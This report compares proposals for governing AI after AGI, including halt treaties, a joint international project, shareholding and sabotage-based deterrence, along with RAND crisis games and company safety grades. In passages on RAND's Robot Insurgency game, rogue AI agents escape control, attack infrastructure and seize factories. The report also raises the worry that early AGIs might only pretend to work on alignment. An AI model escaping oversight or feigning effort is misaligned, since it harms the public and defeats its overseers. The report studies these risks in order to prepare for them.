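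The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across distant computers, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars stay legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for inspectors to rely on interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This estimate counts only people, so if AI could do the research, as at the company that made its discovery on a Monday, inspectors would also have to know what existing models were working on.

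A member accused of cheating would have five days to respond, and other members could ask for an inspection at short notice. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military strikes against a site developing superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but the others could spend that year making sure it could not build superintelligence after leaving.

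### Why the aftermath has to wait

The ban would last until developing superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving their problems over many years, and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single cautious project that everyone could monitor. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

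The draft goes no further into the aftermath because MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, and a plan for sharing the income would not help people killed in that catastrophe. Researchers can't settle the matter by experiment, because today's AI is too weak to take over the world and its mistakes are survivable. Methods that worked on weak systems would have to work the first time on one strong enough to take over.

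*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which grades possible conditions for relaxing a halt, notes that most proposals plan for the halt to end, because a broad halt gives up many of AI's benefits. Someone then has to certify that the conditions have been met. Under MIRI's draft, fundamental changes need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. Either China or the United States could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, and a country that wanted to end it sooner could only withdraw.

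Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do decades of alignment work in that time. Plan A depends on this. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if a very cautious developer tried it, but they call it an irresponsible gamble, because the first AGIs might be unable to solve the problem and people might be unable to tell whether they were really trying. This objection is a good reason to distrust a short pause, but it doesn't make a long one easier to maintain. Scott Alexander's warning that treaties break down applies even more to a treaty meant to last for decades.

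Timing is now a more pressing problem for the draft, which regulates training but mostly leaves people free to run the models they already have. The draft warns that this won't be enough once a model can do much of the work of AI research. As of late 2026, that point may be close. A halt signed next year would probably also need to limit running models, which would be more intrusive and harder to check.

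The halt would start when the two governments signed, and nobody would have to declare that AGI had been reached. The two governments would make all important decisions jointly, and development would stop far short of superintelligence until both agreed to resume. The draft has no scheme for sharing income, though members could receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would bind members directly, and non-members through the supply of chips and the threat of force.

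### A joint project modelled on a satellite network

Governments could also end the race by building AGI together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, a consortium of governments founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. Members held shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they had invested and how much they used the system. The first agreement was temporary and gave the United States most of the power, but other countries gained more power later. MacAskill is sure that many of his specifics are wrong, but he thinks a worked-out design would be valuable if some event suddenly made governments willing to start such a project.

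The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could join later but would not be a founder, because its presence might put China off joining. The shares would go to four groups:

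| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Other members, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies' shares carry no votes. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four of its partners could block it. However, MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the two-thirds rule, not the requirement that six founders agree. Under the draft, if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make even the major decisions alone.

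The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The project is meant to gain a large enough lead to pause for months at a time during an intelligence explosion without anyone overtaking it. Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for more control over its development.

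He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. If it was unclear whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. Governments would then have up to five years to agree on permanent arrangements, with a final deadline of 2045. Few other proposals include a clause triggered by AGI's arrival. But this definition is so demanding that AI could be designing its own successors long before meeting it. The temporary board might therefore have to manage the whole intelligence explosion, and could own a superintelligence before talks about a permanent system began.

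### A project that turns into a government

In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that the board of such a project could end up ruling the world, because it would decide what the AGI obeys. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It could then choose whether to give power back.

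How likely an AGI project is to become a world government depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and whether the project needs outside suppliers. A private company's government would probably take it over before it got that far. A single government might succeed unless threats from other countries held it back. A coalition would be the hardest to hold back, since it could contain the entire chip supply chain and would face fewer strong rivals. The joint project would therefore make a world government more likely, but it would reduce the chance that one person controlled it.

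MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a government of all humanity. One reason is that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The first argument makes the number of people left out seem negligible. The nine founders have about 760 million inhabitants, so more than nine in ten people would live under a world government that they had no real part in choosing.

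Voting shares would be fixed in advance, because one vote per person would let the fastest-growing country take over. With AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens.

The founders' greatest worry should be that the United States would push them out once the project succeeded. It has done something similar before. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that President Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill in 1943 and 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the British off, and they had to develop their own bomb at great expense.

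MacAskill proposes making a takeover physically difficult. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders would have access to switches to turn the data centres off. The project would encrypt its models' weights and split them up, so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These measures would protect well against a sudden change of policy in Washington, but they would stop working if the United States obtained an unlocked copy of the weights and had enough chips of its own to run the models.

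The joint project would begin with an agreement between its founders before AGI exists. The United States would make most decisions but would need its partners' support for the biggest ones. The project would eventually build superintelligence, with pauses along the way. Investors would share the profits, and countries that followed the rules would get a small stake, access to some models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Members would allow inspections of their large training runs, and the project would bar countries that broke the rules from all AI-related trade.

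### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence in 2014, doubts that treaties are the best way to give other countries a stake in AGI and would rather use the stock market. Under his proposal, called open global investment, one or more companies would build AGI and people everywhere could buy their shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% per country. He describes the present system as an imperfect version of this. It has moved closer to his proposal since he wrote, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

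The companies would operate under government rules. An American company could not sell a product that the US government considered unsafe, and the government could stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. American law already protects investors, including foreigners, better than it protects treaty partners. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law.

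Wide shareholding is meant to give powerful people everywhere a personal reason to protect the arrangement. A Chinese official with shares in the leading American company would have less to gain from sabotaging it. Bostrom doesn't think this would persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today, but it might make those projects less urgent.

Bostrom also thinks shareholding would spread the gains more fairly than a nationalised American project. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates that the world's shareholdings score 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere would own none of it. His comparison is fair, but both figures describe a world in which most people own almost nothing. People without savings would have to rely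 on taxes, charities, or public funds that bought shares for them.

Influence could be even less equal than income. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share as illustrative numbers. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Millions of other people could own shares and still have no real say in what the company did.

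One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the windfall, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate did not approach 100%.

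The shareholders whose loyalty protects the company would also have a reason to fight an order to stop training. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies to OpenAI's wealth fund too. Bostrom replies to related criticisms that in his model both the company and the government have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a government project only the government does. Shareholders also have to live in the world that the company creates, so they may care about more than profit. Having two vetoes helps if either the board or the regulator is cautious, but not if both want to win a race.

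Other readers thought nobody should build AGI, and Bostrom answered with an argument about life expectancy. Suppose a woman would live for another 40 years without AGI. If AGI arrives in five years and either kills her or lets her live for another thousand, any chance above 3.5% of the good outcome lengthens her life on average. Bostrom acknowledged that this calculation leaves out much that is relevant. His critic replied that extinction would also end everything that future people might have had, and that nobody has the right to take such a bet for everyone else. The critic's argument is stronger, because a method that can justify a 96% risk of extinction leaves out too much to guide policy. Still, Bostrom believes people are more likely to succeed in aligning AI than in shutting it down.

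His model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes that after that, people will see more clearly what they need and will have superintelligent advisers. He also considers that ownership may hardly matter. If one investor ended up with a thousand galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. But that possibility is unlikely to reassure a worried government in the meantime, and he thinks a visible stake in the company would do more.

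Open global investment is largely an extension of the present system, so no event starts it. Company boards make the decisions, within limits that the host government sets. Development continues to superintelligence at whatever speed those limits allow. Income goes to shareholders and, through taxes, to the public, mainly in the country where the company is based. Company law and national regulation bind the companies, and international agreements could be added later.

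### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. It argues that no great power would let another build superintelligence unopposed. A country that succeeded could dominate the world, and one that lost control of its AI would put everyone in danger, so its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project either way. Each country should therefore expect sabotage if it tries to win alone, and decide not to try.

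The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attacker could escalate in stages:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power plant.
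5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Building data centres underground would offer little protection. It could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. The three believe the threat of attack already exists. They do not recommend attacks, but want governments to make the threat less dangerous by agreeing on what counts as provocation and building data centres far from cities.

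Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Hendrycks and colleagues reject AGI as a threshold. They would instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert knowledge of viruses, and fully autonomous AI research. The last worries them most. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, would do the work of a million people. They think loss of control is likely if anyone lets such a process run at full speed.

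Their strategy would apply immediately in the Monday example. A rival government that heard a rumour would have to decide whether the model was working on its successor or only serving customers. The threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to allow inspections, because a company that can prove its work is harmless is less likely to lose a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets.

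### What follows the standoff

The standoff is not meant to last for decades. Once AI had made countries richer and relations had improved, several countries could jointly supervise a slow process in which AI designed its successors. They would accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. This is the strategy's plan for reaching superintelligence, and it takes up one sentence of the conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain who would supervise the work or what share of the benefits each country would get.

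They are more specific about how much risk is acceptable. They want governments to keep it near three in a million, the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, or 50,000 times that limit. Nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence meets Compton's standard, so a government that applied it might have to wait as long as MIRI recommends.

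They also suggest that, besides taxing AI services and paying out rebates, governments could give every citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power. People could use their portion or rent it out, and nobody else could switch it on. Workers can strike because employers need them, and the keys would give people similar leverage after AI had taken their jobs.

Deterrence depends on AI projects staying easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better protection against hackers and saboteurs could leave missiles as the only credible threat, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between bombing a data centre and letting a rival win. Secret sabotage, by contrast, delays a project without deterring anyone if engineers mistake it for an ordinary fault.

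Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with the first problem by deliberately keeping projects vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against missiles so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI version would be awkward to design, because laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not a rival superpower. MacAskill wants the joint project to withstand even a state's hackers, which would protect its models but weaken this kind of deterrence.

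The three also dismiss a moratorium as ineffective without verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty, published eight months later, includes both. The two designs differ mainly in who may use force and when. Under MIRI's treaty, a country should normally try other measures before attacking, and it must explain any attack publicly and submit it to the Executive Council for review. Under deterrence, each government decides for itself when to attack. That requires no negotiations, but a government could start a war because it mistook a rival's ordinary data centre for a threat.

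Under the deterrence strategy, each country would sabotage a rival's project if it judged the project to be a bid for dominance. Countries would sign no agreement at first, so only the fear of sabotage would restrain them, and they would rely on spies to monitor one another until they agreed to inspections. National governments would stay in charge and would wait to build superintelligence until they trusted one another enough to do it slowly under joint supervision. Citizens might get tax rebates and a share of the computing power, while countries would have to negotiate how to divide the other benefits.

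## Tests of preparedness: crisis games, a study of Europe and company grades

No government has adopted Plan A or any of the other designs, so nobody knows how they would work in practice. Researchers have looked at how ready governments and companies are today. RAND runs games in which officials and experts face imaginary AI crises and say what they would need. Its European branch has studied whether Europe is ready for AGI, and the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their plans for controlling superintelligence. All three efforts found serious gaps, though much of their evidence is expert opinion.

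### Five problems for national security

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd listed five problems that AGI would create for American national security:

1. A country might gain a "wonder weapon", such as a way to overwhelm another country's cyber defences.
2. AGI might shift the balance of power by changing countries' economies and armed forces.
3. People without expert training might become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
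4. AI agents might act in ways that nobody controls.
5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, even if nobody succeeds in building it.

In the first two problems, a gain for the United States is a loss for China and vice versa, but the other three threaten both countries. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) uses the list to look for areas where the two countries might cooperate, and argues that neither could manage the misuse of AGI alone.

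Mitre told RAND that a sensible strategy has to consider all five problems rather than concentrate on one. His main worry was that the US government "is not well prepared" for AGI. He wanted officials to track what the best models can do, and military hackers to experiment with them. The Pentagon's steering committee is now responsible for some of this work.

### How RAND runs a crisis

RAND began its "Day After AGI" games in 2025. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they chose games because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to settle most of its policy in advance. They think the government will more likely make policy in response to particular crises, so it should at least rehearse them.

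The format dates from the 1990s. RAND first used it to study nuclear proliferation, and then simulated a conflict with Iran six times in 1995 to study attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

A game takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In many games they act as the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their advice. Some groups also discuss what might have prevented the crisis.

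A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts then search the notes for the judgements that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the "playbooks" they wanted, meaning plans written and tested before the emergency.

### The Robot Insurgency

In the first turn of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible.

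Four groups played this scenario in 2025, and all of them spent time on that question because their advice depended on the answer:

- If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war, and wanted to stop China from using the confusion to move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks.

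In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. A government that had spent the first week mobilising around Taiwan would now need help from the country it had threatened.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the government could carry out a large shutdown, and they did not know which systems to switch off first. They also wanted to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre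 to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

The players found that they could not quickly trace an AI agent to its maker or tell an accident from an attack. Most of the people who might have helped are employed by AI companies. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

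Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that the players asked for:

1. **Public messaging.** Two groups wanted a plan for telling people what was happening and how to help. They disagreed about whether ordinary people should destroy dangerous machines, since they might also destroy machines that the country needed.
2. **Diplomacy.** Officials would need a way to organise international cooperation within days.
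3. **Targeted shutdowns.** The government would need to switch off vulnerable infrastructure without cutting off the people who depend on it.
4. **AI for defence.** Some players in every group expected to need AI to defend against AI, so they wanted research to continue during the attack.
5. **Rules of engagement.** The armed forces have no rules for fighting an opponent that exists mainly as software.

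The players also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis so that officials on both sides would already understand the threat. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could serve this purpose once it works. In the first message, one government would probably have to tell the other whether it was responsible for the crisis.

A scenario called Two Moonshots is closer to the case of the company that makes its discovery on a Monday. In it, an American company claims to have built AGI, according to Girven, who works on the games at RAND. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice depended on how they each defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same problem, because their contract depended on AGI being built and they could not agree how to recognise when that had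 happened.

### Two reports on 26 games each

RAND has since published two larger reports. One is about losing control of AI and draws on 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026. Each group played one of five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and one in Korea. The analysts collected players' views on what to prepare before a crisis, which decisions would matter most once it began, and which playbooks would help.

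The other report, RAND's *Infinite Potential* study of economic and social effects, also draws on 26 games, held from April 2025 to May 2026. Each group played either an economic crisis or the Business and Civil Society scenario. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could respond. The government would also collect less income tax just as it needed to spend more. Players worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good way to deal with China, because adopting AI faster could cause unrest at home and slowing down could mean losing ground abroad.

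The recommendations in this second report go further into the aftermath of AGI than those from the Robot Insurgency:

- The government should track job losses as they happen and approve emergency spending in advance, so that it starts automatically when losses pass a threshold. OpenAI has proposed much the same thing.
- It should be able to test frontier models itself and not rely on the companies' own reports.
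- It needs playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, from sharing information to emergency intervention.
- It should try out shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care before a crisis leaves no time to think.
- It should coordinate taxes on AI with other countries, so that companies cannot escape them by moving.

These measures would be easier to prepare before a crisis than to improvise during one. A playbook for emergency intervention, for example, could specify in advance who may give orders to an AI company. But somebody still has to write these plans, and a recommendation from a game does not make any official responsible for doing so.

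The two sets of 26 games probably overlap. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, and the loss-of-control games all took place during the period of the economic ones. RAND's summaries do not give the number of shared games. Some of the 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, which were held in Europe or based on European scenarios, may also be double counted.

| Subject of the report | Games | When |
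|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | two months from spring 2025 |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic and social effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |

The rows add up to 80, so there were at most 80 different games, and probably fewer. The findings of the two large reports have not been confirmed by 52 separate groups. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organisation has run hundreds of these simulations.

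### What the games can and cannot show

RAND invites players for their experience and interest in the subject, partly on the recommendation of its own experts, so they are not a random sample of the people who would manage a crisis. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players, of whom seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of twelve had a single government player and nine junior analysts.

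The researchers also write the crises, so the games give no evidence about how likely those crises are. In the Societal Warfare games, players faced a Chinese campaign that stirred up American anger about AI and job losses before turning to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games warns that state officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with the federal government. Similarly, Robot Insurgency could not test whether rogue agents would be competent enough to run a factory.

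The method also makes analysts likely to find a lack of preparation, because they search the notes for capabilities and plans that players wanted, and people in a fictional emergency can always think of something they want. For the economic report, RAND used an AI tool to synthesise the notes and then reviewed the results. The players' warning that AGI could overwhelm the unemployment system is an informed judgement, not a measurement of how many jobs AGI would destroy.

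*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial, and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with those of their countries. These conclusions are similar to RAND's but support them only modestly, because experts on AI policy shaped both sets of games and may share the same assumptions.

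Still, a game can reveal a missing plan quite reliably. If former senior officials do not know how to shut down a fleet of hijacked robots, either there is no procedure or the people who would need it have never heard of it. Either problem would be worth fixing, even if such a hijacking is unlikely. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page describes a common finding of its research, that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before the crisis does.

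Future games could also provide better evidence about which preparations help. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly or who have a finished playbook to criticise. Comparing these groups with the earlier ones would give only rough results, because the groups would be small and made up of different people, but it would be more informative than another wish list.

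### Whether Europe is ready

In December 2025, RAND's European branch and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The study reviews the main arguments that AGI is coming soon and would change the balance of power. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The Centre summarises the study's timeline for AGI as plausibly between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, which now looks cautious.

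The study judged Europe on three dimensions: whether its governments understand where AI is heading (strategic awareness), whether it has AI of its own or something that AI powers need (competitive positioning and leverage), and whether its current policies would still work if AGI arrived much sooner than expected (robustness).

The researchers concluded that Europe is "currently underprepared". RAND reports that Europe hosts just 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and that its models are six to twelve months behind the best. If this continues, European countries may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic importance. The researchers also credit Europe with a large economy, good research and experience in regulation. ASML's position in the chip supply chain gives Europe some leverage.

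Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report with the authority of the Draghi report. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote that report on Europe's competitiveness at the Commission's request, and it has shaped much of the debate on European economic policy since it came out in 2024. According to RAND, the new report should address three questions:

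1. How can Europe benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign?
2. How can it prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change?
3. How can it strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity?

Negele and colleagues would like the report within six months, about half the time Draghi took, followed by a special presentation to the European Council, where the heads of national governments meet. The assignment is broader than the Pentagon committee's because it includes the economy and foreign relations. But a report would only be a first step, and the three questions don't cover whether anyone should build superintelligence.

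At a budget conference in 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added. AI that approaches human reasoning may fall short of AGI, but her remark is a good argument for the kind of study Negele and colleagues proposed.

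The Centre for Future Generations has also tried to plan without settling on a forecast. It describes five futures: AI progress levels off, AI systems automate their own improvement, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, or countries cooperate. It then proposes twenty policies that would help Europe in all five. This is a sensible way to start while experts disagree about dates, but it can leave out some of the most important measures because they would matter in only one future. For example, a rule on when AI may design its successor could be essential if progress continued but would have little effect if it levelled off.

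Britain, which is outside the EU, has invested more in government expertise than the EU has. Its AI Security Institute has £100 million in funding, compared with €46 million for the EU's AI Office, according to RAND. At recent exchange rates, and assuming that the two figures cover similar periods, that is about two and a half times as much in total and about sixteen times as much per person. The institute also studies the automation of AI research. If a British company made the discovery on Monday, the government would have people who could understand the evidence and perhaps repeat the test. Even if they confirmed the result, ministers would still have to decide whether to stop the company, because the institute has no authority to make that political decision.

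### How the companies' grades are set

The Future of Life Institute grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

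Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the categories they knew about. They graded against absolute standards but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each of six categories, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

The category closest to a plan for AGI is existential safety. It has four indicators: the company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of the AI it uses internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

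| Company | Existential safety | Overall | Overall in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | not graded |

Existential safety was the industry's weakest category. The institute writes that no company scores above C-, but the highest grade in its table is D+. The overall grades make the companies look better prepared for superintelligence than the reviewers think they are, because existential safety counts for only a sixth of the total. A company with an F for existential safety and As in the other five categories would get a B+ overall.

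The reviewers gave some credit for research into how models work and for monitoring models' written reasoning. But they objected that "detection is not prevention", since a company might notice its AI escaping and still be unable to stop it. They called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They marked Chinese companies down for "complete passivity" in leaving the subject to their government.

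Several criticisms concern who would decide in an emergency. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a system's deployment without the executives' consent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute notes that when companies endorsed the option of a joint pause in the first half of 2026, they did not define what would start or end it, or who would judge.

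Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, made a stronger claim about the previous edition. He told Euronews that when the companies were asked about their plans to control AGI, "none had a plan".

### The case against the grades

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises companies that publish their models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral is right that outsiders can examine a published model more thoroughly, and that safety rules can concentrate power. But customers can also remove safeguards. Publishing models also doesn't replace a strategy to control superintelligence, and the reviewers found that Mistral's leaders tend to play down or dismiss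 the risk.

Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, was on the panel that proposed a UN agency for AGI. A panel of sceptics about catastrophic risk would probably have graded less harshly, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

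A low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor preparation. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. DeepSeek would still get an F if it had an excellent confidential plan. But secrecy is itself a failing in a coordinated plan, because other companies and governments could not rely on promises they had never seen.

The existential safety category mostly tests whether a company could build AGI without losing control of it. A company could earn an A without saying who should share in the income from AGI or what it would do if a foreign government objected to its next model. The evidence also stops in early June. The attack on Hugging Face came later and might lower OpenAI's next grade. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let in outside evaluators since then, which might raise both companies' grades.

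## What the plans have in common, and whether planning is lacking or too late

None of the main plans for the time after AGI both answers all five questions and has a government's backing. The table lists the four official plans first, then the proposals from companies and researchers.

| Plan | What starts it | Who decides | On to superintelligence? | Who shares the gains | Whom it binds, and how anyone checks |
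|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies and the September call | Capability thresholds, undefined | Companies and their governments, as now | No position | Poorer countries, through a proposed fund | Nobody |
| China's own plans | Nothing | "Humans", unspecified | No limit | Poorer countries, through training and open software | Nobody abroad |
| US–China agreement | An incident, undefined | Each government for itself | No position | Not mentioned | Two governments, no checks |
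| US federal policy | Nothing | Company boards, under pressure from the president | Win the race, no stopping point | Left to the companies | Six companies, morally; auditors they choose |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds, not yet agreed | Its board, within the law | Yes, within limits that rise | Americans, through a wealth fund | OpenAI; published test scores |
| Amodei's proposed law | A large rise in a model's capability | Companies, then a government authority | Yes, more slowly | Americans, through a safety net and capital accounts | American frontier companies; resident evaluators |
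| Plan A | A president's decision to seek a deal | The US and China, later AI on some matters | Yes, around 2040 | Americans most, others a little | Member countries; inspectors and monitored chips |
| MIRI's halt | Two signatures | The US and China jointly | Not until both agree | No scheme for income | Members; inspections, force as a last resort |
| Joint project | A treaty between nine founders | The US, with partners' consent on big decisions | Yes, with pauses | Investors, plus 10% for countries that comply | Members; inspections of large training runs |
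| Worldwide shareholding | Nothing | Company boards, within national rules | Yes, as fast as the rules allow | Shareholders and taxpayers | Companies; ordinary law |
| Deterrence | A rival's bid for dominance | National governments | Later, under joint supervision | Citizens at home; the rest by negotiation | Nobody at first; spies and sabotage |

### Where the gaps are

The plans most often lack a clear trigger for when their duties begin. Six of the eleven either have no trigger or depend on thresholds or incidents that nobody has defined. The trigger in Amodei's law is only slightly clearer, since somebody would still have to decide how large a rise in capability counts. Without a clear trigger, the rest of a plan may have no effect, because a company or government that dislikes its duties can deny that they have begun.

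The next gap is how countries would divide the gains. Only Plan A and the joint project give a figure for other countries' share of the income. A foreign government that expects no share has little reason to accept inspections, so this gap also makes the plans harder to enforce.

All seven proposals from companies and researchers take a position on superintelligence. Six would have it built eventually, and MIRI's would forbid it until both governments agreed that it was safe. None of the four official plans sets a limit on superintelligence or a speed for developing it.

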